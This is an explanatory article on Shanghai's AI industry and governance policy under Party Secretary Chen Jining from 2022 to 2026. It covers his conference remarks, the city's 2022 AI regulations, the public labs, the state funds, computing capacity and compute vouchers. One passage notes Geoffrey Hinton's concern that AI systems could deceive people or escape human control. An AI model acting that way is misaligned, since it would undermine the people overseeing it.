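# Shanghai's AI Industry and Governance Policy under Party Secretary Chen Jining, 2022–2026

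## Chen Jining's office and what he said about AI

Chen Jining is a Chinese environmental engineer and politician who led Shanghai as its Party Secretary, the head of the city's Communist Party committee. He took the post on 28 October 2022. During his tenure the city funded artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories, companies, computing power and training data, hosted China's main AI conference every summer, and promised its own safety measures. On 24 November 2026 the authorities announced that he was under investigation, and on 7 December the Party replaced him.

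Chen, who is 62, spent most of his working life in universities. He studied environmental engineering at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate at Imperial College London with a thesis on modelling a sewage treatment process, and returned to Tsinghua to teach in 1998. He became its president in 2012. He was then appointed minister of environmental protection in 2015 and mayor of Beijing in 2017, according to *Shanghai Party Chief Chen Jining Under Investigation* (Lin, 2026), published by the business outlet Caixin. In October 2022 he joined the Politburo, the group of about two dozen leaders near the top of the Party, and succeeded Li Qiang, later China's premier, as Party secretary of Shanghai.

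The Shanghai post often leads to higher office. Xi Jinping held it in 2007, and CNN's reporter Zhuang (2026), in *Key Chinese Communist Party figure placed under corruption probe*, counted Chen among Xi's potential successors. Chen therefore had good reason to keep his public remarks close to the national line, and his recorded remarks on AI follow it closely.

### Who makes policy in Shanghai

The Party Secretary leads the municipal Party committee and outranks the mayor, who is usually one of the committee's deputy secretaries. The committee sets direction, often through documents called "opinions", which set goals for officials but do not have the force of law. The city's legislature, the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, passes binding local regulations. The mayor's government provides most of the practical detail and money through its departments, which issue measures, action plans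 and subsidy schemes. The most important department for AI is the Commission of Economy and Informatization (the economy commission).

The central leadership in Beijing outranks all of these bodies. In July 2023 the Party's national anti-corruption body opened a case against Dong Yunhu, the head of the city's legislature. The South China Morning Post reported that Chen called a meeting that same evening to pass on Beijing's decision. Chen had great power over the city's institutions, but in such a case his role was to relay the decision and declare support for it.

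"Chen's policy" is therefore an imprecise phrase. The legislature adopted the city's main AI law, the 2022 Regulations, five weeks before he arrived, so he inherited it from Li Qiang's tenure. On 24 July 2026, the Party committee that Chen led adopted the 2026 Opinions, a policy document on AI development and governance. Of the city's AI policies, this one can most reasonably be attributed to him, though it was a committee decision and followed national priorities. Government departments issued most of the city's AI programmes between these two documents, under two mayors, Gong Zheng and then Zhu Zhongming. It is not possible to tell from the issuing department's name whether Chen pushed for a scheme, amended it or merely allowed it. He can fairly be held responsible for the general direction of the city's policy over four years, but attributing a particular subsidy to him would require separate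 evidence.

### Chen at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference

Shanghai has held the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) every year since 2018. Companies show products and sign deals there, researchers give talks, and officials announce new alliances and policies. South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping calls for 'openness', opposes 'one country' rule in AI* (2026) described it as China's largest annual event for the AI industry. By 2024 the conference also had a second title, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance.

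The 2026 conference drew representatives from 102 countries and international organisations and more than 400,000 visitors, according to organisers' figures in China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). Intended purchases reached 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion), which the newspaper called a record. Two years earlier, it had reported agreements worth more than 40 billion yuan. The two totals evidently count different things, and neither represents money already spent.

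WAIC was the one fixed occasion each year for Chen, as Party Secretary of the host city, to appear before the AI industry. It is therefore the natural place to look for his views on AI, but it offers surprisingly little evidence of them.

The 2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) opened on 6 July at the Shanghai Expo Center, eight months after Chen took office and during the first rush of interest in ChatGPT. *WAIC 2023 gets underway in Shanghai* (He, 2023) reported more than 400 exhibitors. *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (Shanghai Information Office, 2023) places Chen and Mayor Gong in the audience and treats their attendance as a sign of the city's support for AI, which it calls one of Shanghai's three strategic industries. A photo caption in the same article describes Chen as speaking at the ceremony, so he very probably gave a speech. The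 article includes none of it, although it reports at some length what Elon Musk and executives from Huawei and Microsoft said.

China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) reports that Chen, at the opening of the 2024 conference, looked forward to "positive responses" from governments, scientists and industry, and added that "joint actions will promote AI to benefit mankind". This seems to be the only direct quotation from Chen at any of the four conferences. The conference released the Shanghai Declaration, a non-binding statement on global AI governance, on 4 July, and Chen was probably asking for support for it.

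Chen named no risk in that sentence and made no commitment on the city's behalf. Other speakers at the same conference were more specific. Zhou Bowen, director of the city-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, said that spending on AI security lagged far behind spending on talent and computing power, and put its share of investment at only 1 percent. (The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so English translations switch between the two.) Zhou's published remarks don't include an explanation of how he arrived at the figure, but it can be checked, and no comparable statement by Chen is on record.

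On 24 July 2025, two days before WAIC opened, Chen met a group of visiting experts. They included Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI and who now warns that such systems could escape human control. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) is a short summary from the city's own social media account, and it paraphrases Chen throughout. According to the summary, he called AI a strategic priority for Shanghai's development and encouraged the experts to work together more closely through WAIC, with the aim of a robust governance framework that would steer AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction". The summary also says the visitors praised the city's progress in innovation and governance, but it is weak evidence of what they thought because it comes from their host.

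According to Geopolitechs (2025), a website that follows Chinese technology policy, Hinton arrived in Shanghai on 22 July for a series of talks among scientists on AI safety, and deceptive behaviour by AI systems was one of his main concerns. The talks produced a statement called the Shanghai Consensus, which other participants presented on the evening of 25 July. It called on developers of the most advanced models to test them thoroughly before release, with outside assessors, and to tell governments when a model reaches a dangerous capability, such as being able to help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon. It also asked countries to agree on red lines for AI development that they could verify. The city's summary of Hinton's meeting with Chen mentions none of this, though it may have been discussed and left out.

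Li Qiang, Chen's predecessor and by then premier, gave the keynote at the opening on 26 July. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters provisionally in Shanghai, and spoke of balancing development with safety. The official account, which Geopolitechs translated, mentions Chen once, near the end, to record that he took part.

Chen presided over the opening of WAIC on 17 July 2026. Xi Jinping gave the keynote (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026). It was the first time Xi had attended WAIC in person, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026). No text of what Chen said that morning seems to survive. He addressed AI again in August, after the Party committee had adopted the 2026 Opinions.

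The record from the four conferences consists of one quoted sentence and one official paraphrase, but a few ideas recur in them. The plainest is that AI is a strategic priority for Shanghai. Chen said so in 2025, and the city's press office had said much the same in 2023. This claim about where the city will direct its effort can be checked against its budgets and programmes.

Chen also said that AI should develop safely and under some form of governance. His recorded remarks are vaguest on this subject. In them he names no danger, places no requirement on any company and sets no deadline, so any substance has to come from the rules and funding that the city's institutions adopted.

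Chen's most frequent theme, and his least distinctive, was international cooperation. He appealed for joint action in 2024, and in 2025 he asked foreign and Chinese experts to pool their knowledge. Li Qiang's 2025 keynote combined development, safety and cooperation in much the same way, and the two men's statements on AI governance are hard to tell apart. Chen's remarks are better evidence of what a senior official was expected to say about AI than of any view particular to him.

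### The investigation and the surviving record

A two-sentence official announcement on 24 November 2026 said that Chen was under investigation by the Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection and the state's National Commission of Supervision for "suspected severe violations of discipline and laws", according to Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026). The phrase is a common euphemism for corruption, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Shanghai party pledges loyalty to Beijing as top official faces investigation* (2026). Reuters could not reach Chen for comment, and it was unclear whether the authorities had let him hire a lawyer.

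The authorities have not published what they think he did. Bishop (2026) wrote in *Another Politburo member goes down*, a newsletter on Chinese politics, "We have no idea what got him in trouble." Nothing official connects the case with AI policy, AI companies or the city's spending on either, and the allegation remains unproven. A trial might not settle much because, as Reuters noted, the Party controls the courts and a conviction would be almost certain.

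Chen is the fourth sitting Politburo member to fall since 2025, after the generals He Weidong and Zhang Youxia and the former Xinjiang Party chief Ma Xingrui. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining* (2026) called the pattern unprecedented. This political setting has nothing to do with AI, and the case has not yet exposed anything wrong with Shanghai's AI programmes, so it would be a mistake to judge them by his fall.

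Shanghai's Party leadership met late on the night of the announcement and pledged "absolute loyalty to the party", as it had declared its support under Chen when Dong Yunhu fell in 2023. The post was vacant for just under two weeks. On 7 December the Party's Central Committee named Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and Politburo member, to hold it alongside his existing duties, according to Xinhua's *CPC Central Committee appoints Zhang Guoqing* (2026). Zhang built his early career in the state arms industry and, as vice premier, has overseen industry and state-owned firms. He told Shanghai's officials to "take this as a lesson", according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *China taps vice premier to lead Shanghai after shock purge* (2026). In the same report, Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group read the choice as a sign that Xi's next term would focus on technology security and industrial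 policy. If Wang is right, support for AI in Shanghai is unlikely to shrink because Chen has gone, though Zhang had been in the job for only a day at the time of that forecast.

More immediately, Chen's fall has made it harder to establish what he said. According to press reports, officials worked into the early hours after the announcement to remove mentions of him from the city's government websites. When Chen Liangyu lost the same post in September 2006, his photograph and speeches also disappeared quickly from official sites, as Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, observed at the time. Xinhua's Chinese-language notice of the handover to Zhang, *上海市委主要负责同志职务调整 张国清兼任上海市委书记* (2026), describes the change only as an "adjustment" in the city's leadership and does not mention Chen Jining.

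None of Chen's words survive from the 2023 or 2026 WAIC openings. This is weak evidence that he said nothing of interest there, since fuller Chinese reports may once have existed. His surviving remarks come from state newspapers and the city's own press office, which had reason to make him sound agreeable. The city's AI policies are easier to trace than Chen's own views. The legislature, the Party committee and the government's departments adopted them in their own names, and the most important of the city's AI laws was already in force when Chen arrived.

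## The 2022 regulations on promoting the AI industry

The standing committee of Shanghai's legislature adopted the *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022) on 22 September 2022, and they took effect on 1 October. Chen arrived later that month, and his administration had to carry them out. This was a big job because the 2022 Regulations contain few finished rules and many instructions for city departments to write rules, draw up lists or set up bodies later.

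Xinhua's *Shanghai municipal legislature rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (2022) called the law China's first provincial-level regulation on AI (Shanghai has the rank of a province). Its main purpose is to promote the industry. Yan Rui, director of legal affairs at the standing committee, told Wang (2022), in *Shanghai heads for AI high ground*, that it "places emphasis on industry innovation and guidance for future development". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the law as *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022). CSET's summary gives the law's aims as bringing together computing infrastructure, finance and talent for the city's AI companies and using AI in municipal government, and does not mention risk. Only seven of the law's 72 articles are in the chapter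 on governance and security.

Article 6 puts the economy commission in charge of the AI sector and also makes it responsible for planning the industry and promoting its growth. The cyberspace administration handles online content, and the market regulator handles standards and product quality.

### What the law offered companies

Article 13 covers compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. It requires the economy commission and two other departments to write procedures for supplying public computing resources, build shared platforms, and make sure that small and medium-sized firms can easily use them. The departments can also give out extra computing power as a reward. These measures would most obviously help young companies that cannot afford their own chips. However, the article sets no price or quantity and reserves no share for small firms, so its value depended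 on later budgets.

Article 16 covers the testing of algorithms, and its measures for companies are all voluntary. The city "encourages" firms or outside testers to evaluate their models. If a model affects the public interest, the city encourages its developer to send the evaluation to the economy commission and to explain in plain language what the algorithm is for and how it works. The commission is also to "explore" a filing system for models that have been tested, with attention to their data sets, design and training. The article also covers the trade in algorithms, and under it the city asks industry bodies for a catalogue of recommended models to make buying one less risky.

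Article 17 supports building data sets and tools for annotation, which means labelling examples so that a model can learn from them. It also directs the economy commission to survey the data the industry already holds. Under Article 18, city officials must publish and update a list of public data that companies can use. They must also release health and self-driving data by category and tier, presumably to keep the more sensitive records under tighter control. Small firms and individual developers are to have fair access. Companies can sell data products through the Shanghai Data Exchange.

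Article 33 covers funding but gives no amounts. The city is to set up an AI development fund and other government-managed funds, with a focus on early-stage projects and fast-growing start-ups. The article also encourages state-owned capital to invest in AI, and the regulator of state assets should supervise such investments in a way that helps the sector. Officials should also help AI companies list on the Science and Technology Innovation Board, the Shanghai stock exchange's market for technology firms.

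Article 50 makes Pudong, the large district on the city's eastern side, a testing ground. It calls for trials of connected vehicles in commercial operation, AI medical devices, AI-assisted drugs, drones and unmanned ships. Pudong is also to work out how to value computing power, models and data sets, which would help companies sell them or borrow against them. Detailed rules for driverless vehicles soon appeared in Pudong's government gazette of April 2023, but they implement a separate regulation, so they are only partly a result of Article 50.

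### The governance chapter

Article 65 is the chapter's main provision. It requires the city government to keep its rules up to date as AI changes, abolishing old ones where necessary, and to "explore" graded regulation and sandbox regulation. Graded regulation applies stricter rules to riskier uses of AI and lighter rules to the rest. Sandbox regulation lets a company try a new product under supervision, with some rules relaxed, before the full rules apply.

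Under the article's grading, high-risk products and services go on a list and must pass a compliance review based on "necessity, legitimacy and controllability". Low- and medium-risk products are subject to "pre-disclosure and post-control" (the official translation), under which the supplier discloses information beforehand and the authorities exercise control afterwards. The stated aim of this lighter treatment is to get products into trial use. The municipal government is to write the procedures separately.

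Article 65 allows departments to list minor illegal acts in AI development that will carry no administrative penalty. Officials would instead respond with criticism, guidance or a face-to-face meeting. Wang treated this as a highlight of the law and quoted a Shanghai lawyer, Weng Guanxing, who argued that research involves constantly making mistakes and that tolerating minor errors in research and development is an international convention. The comparison is loose, because the clause covers illegal acts and a failed experiment is not one.

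Article 65 extended to AI Shanghai's existing practice of listing minor business violations that officials would not penalize. According to Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *上海市再推出 4 份企业轻微违法免罚清单* (2021), the city published four such lists in 2021 alone, covering market regulation, water, planning and the culture market. National law already let officials waive penalties for trivial offences, but its wording was general and front-line staff were often afraid to use it. Detailed lists made it safer for them to do so. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research and regulation, describes the sandbox as a way to make room for research and testing, but its remark that Shanghai "even goes so far as to tolerate minor rule violations" makes the clause sound bolder than it was.

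Article 66 orders the city to set up an expert committee on AI ethics with six duties:

1. Take the lead in writing ethical guidelines for AI.
2. Guide universities, institutes and companies in research on AI ethics, and promote participation in debates and rule-making in China and abroad.
3. Encourage AI companies to build their own systems for ethical safety.
4. Assess the potential risks of AI in key areas such as daily life, health and public security.
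5. Give advice on ethics, including to government departments that are making decisions.
6. Raise public awareness.

The fourth duty comes closest to oversight, but the article gives the committee no power to demand documents from a company or to stop a product.

Article 67 prohibits AI products and services that endanger state or public security, endanger a user's safety or property, or infringe privacy. It also bans discrimination by ethnicity, race, sex, age, occupation or religious belief, and the use of algorithms for price discrimination, consumer fraud or unfair competition. "Deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters media, such as deepfakes, may not be used for anything the state prohibits. A last item covers any other breach of law, public order or "fine customs". Much of this was already illegal under national law, and the article sets no penalties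 of its own.

Article 68 requires companies that provide biometric identification, such as face recognition, to have technical safeguards and a system for managing their algorithms. The cyberspace administration supervises them. Under Article 69, employers who use AI to help decide on hiring, promotion, job assignment or discipline must obey the law and ethical norms and may not set discriminatory conditions. The article does not give workers a right to know that an algorithm was used or to challenge the result, so an applicant rejected by a biased system might never know it was used.

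### Two products under Article 65

Suppose a Shanghai hospital wants a tool that marks possible tumours on CT scans, and its office staff want a writing assistant to draft letters. Article 65 does not define "high-risk" or give criteria for it, so assume that the city has put the diagnosis tool on the high-risk list and regards the writing assistant as low-risk.

The diagnosis tool needs a compliance review covering necessity, legitimacy and controllability, but the law does not define these terms. A reviewer might reasonably take them to mean that the hospital needs the tool, that its purpose and its use of patient records are lawful, and that a doctor can overrule it. The law also does not specify who carries out the review, whether the developer or the hospital applies, what evidence they must provide, or what happens if the tool fails. It is unclear whether a new version of the software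 needs a new review, which would matter a good deal for a product whose maker updates it every few months.

The tool would also have to be registered as a medical device under national rules, and the city promises in Article 45 to help with that. Article 65 also leaves it to the later procedures to determine whether the municipal review adds to the national one or accepts its result.

The writing assistant needs no review, so the hospital can start using it once the supplier has disclosed certain information. The regulations also leave it to later rules to specify what the supplier must disclose and whether the information goes to a regulator, the hospital or the public. Suppose the assistant then puts one patient's details into a letter to another. Article 67 forbids infringements of privacy whatever the product's risk level, and "post-control" should begin at this point, perhaps with an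 order to fix or withdraw the software, though the article names no power to issue one. If the breach counted as minor and appeared on the no-penalty list, the supplier might receive only an informal reprimand.

Different rules apply if the supplier offers the assistant to the public. Mok (2024), in *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, summarises the procedures that Shanghai's cyberspace administration issued on 30 April 2024 for generative AI services with "public opinion attributes" or a "capacity for social mobilization". *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) explains the first term as the ability to influence public opinion, as forums and blogs do, and the second as the ability to encourage or organise collective action. The procedures probably wouldn't cover an assistant for one hospital's staff.

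In its report for 2024, the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality counted 60 large models that had completed this filing. Its report for 2025 gave a total of 137. But whether a service must file depends on its possible influence on the public, not on the harm that a missed tumour could do to a patient. Article 65 seems better suited to that sort of risk.

### What the city had done by 2026

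Chinese-language web searches turn up no high-risk list under Article 65, no procedures for the compliance review, no list of minor offences specific to AI, and no trace of the Article 66 ethics committee. They may still exist, since a department could have issued the documents internally or under other titles, and the committee could meet without publicity. But a list of products that need approval is of little use if suppliers cannot find it.

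The evidence is most specific on minor offences. On 30 March 2023, six months after the 2022 Regulations took effect, the economy commission issued a no-penalty list for its whole area of work, valid until May 2028. None of the list's seven items concerns AI. Three cover radio equipment, three cover the control of sensitive chemicals, and one covers using more electricity than a contract allows. For instance, a person who uses a radio frequency without a licence escapes a penalty only if they are a first-time offender, stop promptly, have caused no harmful interference, dismantle and destroy the equipment, and have made no money from it. Under a note to the list, other minor offences within the commission's field also go unpunished if they meet the conditions in national law, so an AI company might still benefit. Another department could also have written a list for AI.

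The city already had bodies that resembled the ethics committee. The economy commission announced one in *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019). The committee on AI strategy that Article 7 requires was already meeting in February 2022, seven months before the law passed. Officials may have thought that existing experts could do the ethics committee's work. Ethical guidelines for ChatGPT-style models appeared in Shanghai in July 2023, but SHINE's *Ethical guidelines, risk assessment on AI released at WAIC* (2023) credits them to Tongji University.

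The law's promotional provisions are much easier to trace. In October 2023 five departments issued measures to support large models, and in December 2024 the city government issued the Model Shanghai plan for using them across the economy. Both cite the 2022 Regulations as a law they implement. A voucher scheme of July 2025 eventually funded compute for smaller firms too. Article 42 called for standards that classify robots by level of intelligence, and the Science and Technology Commission reported two such guides in 2024, for humanoid robots and for AI that controls a physical body.

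One list that the law called for certainly exists. Article 46 provides for a catalogue of AI uses to promote, which the economy commission issued in December 2023 as *上海人工智能示范应用清单（2023）* (2023). It describes 21 applications, "on the premise of safety and compliance". They include both products in the example above, software that reads CT scans to help doctors with diagnosis and writing aids built on large models. Under Article 46, public institutions must also take the lead in adopting what the catalogue contains. Public hospitals are thus officially encouraged to use a diagnosis tool, but the procedure for reviewing the tool's risks, if there is one, is hard to find.

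The city's own account of its progress also emphasises industrial growth. Under a heading about improvements to the "governance system", the Science and Technology Commission's report for 2025 names five documents, all of them programmes for industrial growth. They cover cloud computing, open-source software, robots, AI in manufacturing and the wider use of AI.

The central government may have overtaken Shanghai on AI regulation. ChatGPT was released two months after the 2022 Regulations took effect, and by April 2023 the national cyberspace regulator had published draft rules for generative AI. In April 2026, ten national agencies issued measures on the ethical review of AI research, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). City officials had good reason to wait for national rules before writing their own. But the 2026 Opinions again promised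 graded regulation, which suggests that the system outlined in 2022 was still unfinished.

### Shenzhen's law

Shenzhen, a technology centre in southern China, adopted a similar law on 30 August 2022, three weeks before Shanghai, but it took effect a month after Shanghai's. The official explanation printed with CSET's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022) calls the Shenzhen law China's first special legislation for the AI industry. This does not contradict Shanghai's claim to the first provincial-level regulation, because Shenzhen is not a province.

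The two laws grade risk in nearly the same way. Shenzhen's requires advance assessment and risk warnings for high-risk applications, and disclosure followed by tracking for the others. It also leaves the detailed measures to the city government. Both city laws use the term "high-risk." *AI Governance in Higher Education* contrasts the European Union's AI Act, which has a "high-risk" category, with China's regulations, which it says do not use the term. This is true of the national rules on generative AI that the paper discusses.

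Shenzhen's law is firmer in several places. It requires developers to explain algorithms that affect the public interest, while Shanghai only encourages them to. It tasks an ethics committee with supervising whether companies follow ethical norms, and makes the city's industry bureau responsible for the committee's daily work. Its list of prohibited acts is close to Shanghai's, but it adds that violators will face punishment or liability under national laws on security, personal information and consumer rights. Shenzhen's law has no equivalent to Shanghai's separate articles on biometrics and on AI in employment, or to its clause on unpunished minor offences.

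Shenzhen's legislators became more cautious about medical AI while drafting their law. They removed a fast-track system for approving tests of medical AI products from the draft, according to the South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China's artificial intelligence hub*, and the final law only encourages hospitals to use such products. There is no obvious public record of Shenzhen's ethics committee or its detailed grading measures. According to a document on the Shenzhen Municipal Health Commission's website, the city had no local indicators for evaluating the governance of medical AI as of April 2025. A Shenzhen hospital with the same tumour-marking tool would have had little more local guidance than one in Shanghai.

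## Support for laboratories, model companies, compute and data

The 2022 Regulations directed city departments to supply AI companies with compute, data and finance, but left the amounts to later programmes. The departments set many of these amounts between 2023 and 2026. The city also backs two public research institutes, and its state-owned funds have bought stakes in private AI companies.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

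*Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020) reports that Gong Zheng, then acting mayor, unveiled the Shanghai AI Laboratory at WAIC on 11 July 2020. The Laboratory therefore predates Chen's tenure as Party Secretary. The *Profile* of the Laboratory by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, places it among the state-backed institutes that build advanced AI. The Laboratory also studies AI safety.

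Its director, Zhou Bowen, spent 14 years at IBM, where he became chief scientist of the Watson Group, and four at the online retailer JD.com. His Tsinghua University staff page, *Bowen Zhou*, dates his appointment as director and chief scientist to April 2024 and lists him as the founder of the company Frontis.ai.

The Laboratory's budget does not seem to be public, which leaves a serious gap in any account of the city's AI spending. In 2025 the city's science commission and the Laboratory jointly offered one-year research grants of 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) per project, according to NYU Shanghai's *2025 STCSM Special Program on Fundamental Research* (2025). That would support a small university team but would cover little of the cost of training a large model.

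The Laboratory publishes many of its models for anyone to download. Its main series is called Intern (书生). On 4 February 2026 it released Intern-S1-Pro, a model for scientific work with one trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The model consists partly of 512 specialised sub-networks, or "experts", and uses only eight of them at a time. About 22 billion parameters are therefore active at once, so the model needs much less computing power to run than its size suggests. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026), the Laboratory called it the largest open-source model of its kind in the world, though this refers to its size, not its quality.

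The Laboratory also gives away data and tools. By its own count, its platform OpenDataLab has more than 7,700 datasets and 140,000 registered users. Its program MinerU, which converts ordinary documents into text for training models, has more than 300,000 users. Researchers outside Shanghai can use all of this, so the city's funding also helps its rivals.

### The Shanghai Innovation Institute

The Ministry of Education and the city set up the Shanghai Innovation Institute (上海创智学院) in 2024, and by May 2026 it had enrolled more than 800 PhD candidates in AI, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Boosts AI Corporate Development With Additional Funds* (2026). The fullest account is an article from the state magazine Outlook Weekly, available in English as Fudan University's *Advancing AI as a "Nascent Industry"* (2026). The city helped build the institute's computing facilities and gave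 it full control over its spending. Staff choose projects much as an investor would, and count downloads and outside investment as results alongside papers. The institute says that students and staff have founded 24 companies, together valued at more than 3 billion yuan.

Chen visited the institute on 11 September 2026, about ten weeks before the investigation was announced. The city government's account of the visit paraphrases him at length, and his remarks were more specific than anything on record from WAIC. He called the institute a testing ground for reform and AI a long-term strategic task. He asked staff and students to take on risky basic research, look for new model architectures and work closely with industry. He also wanted them to be patriotic, and told the institute to look after its students' health. The account does not mention the safety of AI systems.

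Under the economy commission's measures of July 2025, a new AI institute led by a prominent scientist can apply for up to 500 million yuan over three to five years.

### Mosu Space and the 2023 measures

Mosu Space (模速空间), officially called the Shanghai Foundation Model Innovation Center in English, is an incubator for large-model companies on the riverside in Xuhui, a district in western Shanghai. According to Guangming Daily, the city and district gave it five shared services when it opened on 28 September 2023: open data, model testing, compute scheduling, help with finance, and general business support. A start-up could rent computing power or have a model tested without building its own infrastructure.

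Three weeks later the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization and four other departments issued the city's measures on large models. They promised developers a subsidy of up to 10 percent on compute rented from suppliers enrolled in the city's scheduling system, and offered a reward to companies that installed AI computing equipment in Shanghai by the end of 2024. State bodies were to open their operations to large models and give preference to products that had passed testing. The measures give no total budget and no amounts for the "special rewards" promised for major results.

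Xi Jinping visited the Mosu Space incubator in April 2025. He urged Shanghai to draw lessons from its success in nurturing AI companies through a large-model "ecosystem", and to take the lead in both AI development and governance. His remarks, which city documents have quoted ever since, probably protected the incubator's funding.

The number of tenants depends on which companies are counted. Outlook Weekly reported growth from just over 100 companies in 2024 to more than 200 by April 2026. But in July 2025 the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025) had already credited the centre with attracting more than 500 "AI+" enterprises. The larger figure presumably includes companies that use the centre or have moved nearby. Outlook Weekly also placed more than 60 percent of Shanghai's registered large-model companies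 inside Mosu Space. Three months later, China Daily's *Key policies give Shanghai AI advantage* (2026) put the share for the whole of Xuhui at "more than a quarter". Both statements could be strictly true, since 60 percent is more than a quarter, but a writer who knew the higher figure would not describe the share that way.

### State investment in model companies

Shanghai invests in AI mainly through a "fund of funds", set up in July 2024, which puts public money into other investment funds as well as directly into companies. By April 2026 its managers had approved investments of more than 7 billion yuan. According to Outlook Weekly, a quarter of the Shanghai AI companies that raised money in 2025 had received money from the fund or the funds it invests in. The magazine put the fund's size at 10 billion yuan in April, but Tang Wenkan, the head of the economy commission, put it at 22.5 billion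 in May. The city may have enlarged the fund, or one figure may be a long-term target.

There are also several smaller funds. In January 2025 the city launched one for large models and another for robots, each with an initial 1 billion yuan, according to CDO Magazine's *Shanghai Launches CNY 2 Bn AI Investment Funds* (2025). Xuhui has its own 2 billion yuan fund for young founders.

MiniMax is the best-documented success. A fund manager under the state-owned Shanghai International Group invested an undisclosed amount in the company in 2023, when dozens of Chinese start-ups were building similar models. Outlook Weekly credits the investment with helping to keep MiniMax in Shanghai. The company listed in Hong Kong early in 2026 and reports having more than 230 million users and earning over 70 percent of its revenue abroad. Its founder, Yan Junjie, praised the city's officials for understanding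 the industry, but having a state shareholder gives him a strong incentive to do so.

StepFun, another Shanghai developer, raised more than 5 billion yuan in January 2026, the largest single round for a Chinese large-model company in a year. Outlook Weekly presents this as a result of the city's financing system but does not give the state's share, so the 5 billion cannot be counted as public money. Three Shanghai chip designers, MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX, also went public in Shanghai or Hong Kong around the turn of the year.

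The city has begun to invest even earlier. Lin, the former leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, has founded a laboratory called Pragmatik, and the Shanghai government is one of its investors. Pragmatik had no model, product or demonstration when The Next Web published *The man who built Qwen has a new lab*. Officials are relying on Lin's record, and some investments of this kind will fail.

### Computing power

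The Model Shanghai plan, which the city government's general office issued on 20 December 2024, contains the city's clearest numerical targets. By the end of 2025, Shanghai was to have more than 100 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity, about 50 open training datasets for particular industries, and three to five incubators for large models. The plan named six sectors where the models were to be used: finance, manufacturing, education, health care, culture and tourism, and city management. It also called for Chinese-made chips and cheaper electricity for data centres.

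Shanghai comfortably passed its computing target, reaching 120 EFLOPS, or 120 billion billion calculations per second (Tan, 2026, *IT a Significant Contributor to Shanghai's Growth*). The total was 170 EFLOPS by the opening of WAIC in July 2026, Wenhui Daily reported (沈, 2026, *从破题到奔向万亿，上半年上海三大先导产业制造业产值同比增长14.5%*). These figures measure what the equipment could do at full speed, not how many chips are idle or how many are of a kind that developers want.

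It is also unclear whether Shanghai has been gaining on the rest of China. The city's capacity was still below 100 EFLOPS in July 2025, when officials expected to pass that mark later in the year, so it grew by at least 70 percent in the following twelve months. National capacity doubled over roughly the same period, according to a summary of official data carried by the broker Webull (2026). A speaker quoted in *Shanghai aims to 'unlock' big ideas of AI* (Wang, 2026) put the city's share of the national total at 10 percent in March 2026, and the economy commission's figure in May was about 8 percent.

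Adding capacity does not make compute affordable. Xinmin Evening News reported that in January 2025 members of the city's political advisory body complained of badly sited data centres, high building and running costs, and heavy electricity use. The city responded with a set of vouchers that July.

### How the vouchers work

On 28 July 2025, the economy commission announced vouchers worth 1 billion yuan: 600 million for compute, 300 million for the use of other companies' models, and 100 million for corpora. *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) confirms the first two sums. *Shanghai to Offer USD1.4 Billion of AI Subsidies to Drive Adoption, Innovation* (Jin, 2025) reported a total ten times as large, apparently because of an error in converting Chinese units.

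The city pays up to 30 percent of compute rent, up to 50 percent of a contract for an outside model, and up to 30 percent of the price of a corpus. The last two subsidies are capped at 5 million yuan each. For young, small firms, the city and district together can cover all compute rent for up to a year.

Suppose a Shanghai start-up is building the tumour-marking tool from the earlier example. *关于组织2026年度上海市"模塑申城"工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), a call for subsidy applications from 上海市经济信息化委, includes a sample form for a company that rents 128 Nvidia A800 chips for 90 days, or 11,520 chip-days. At an assumed price of 200 yuan per chip per day, the rent is 2.304 million yuan. Suppose the start-up also spends 1 million yuan on an outside language model to draft its reports and 600,000 yuan on a corpus of CT images.

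| Purchase | Bill (yuan) | Maximum rate | Subsidy (yuan) | Firm pays (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2,304,000 | 30% | 691,200 | 1,612,800 |
| Outside model | 1,000,000 | 50% | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Corpus | 600,000 | 30% | 180,000 | 420,000 |
| Total | 3,904,000 | | 1,371,200 | 2,532,800 |

The vouchers would cover about 35 percent of the bill. Under the 2023 measures, the start-up could have claimed at most 230,400 yuan, all of it for compute. If it moved into one of the city's "AI towns", subsidised business districts for AI companies, it might qualify for a 100 percent rate on up to 1 million yuan of each voucher. Its own share would then fall to 1.304 million yuan.

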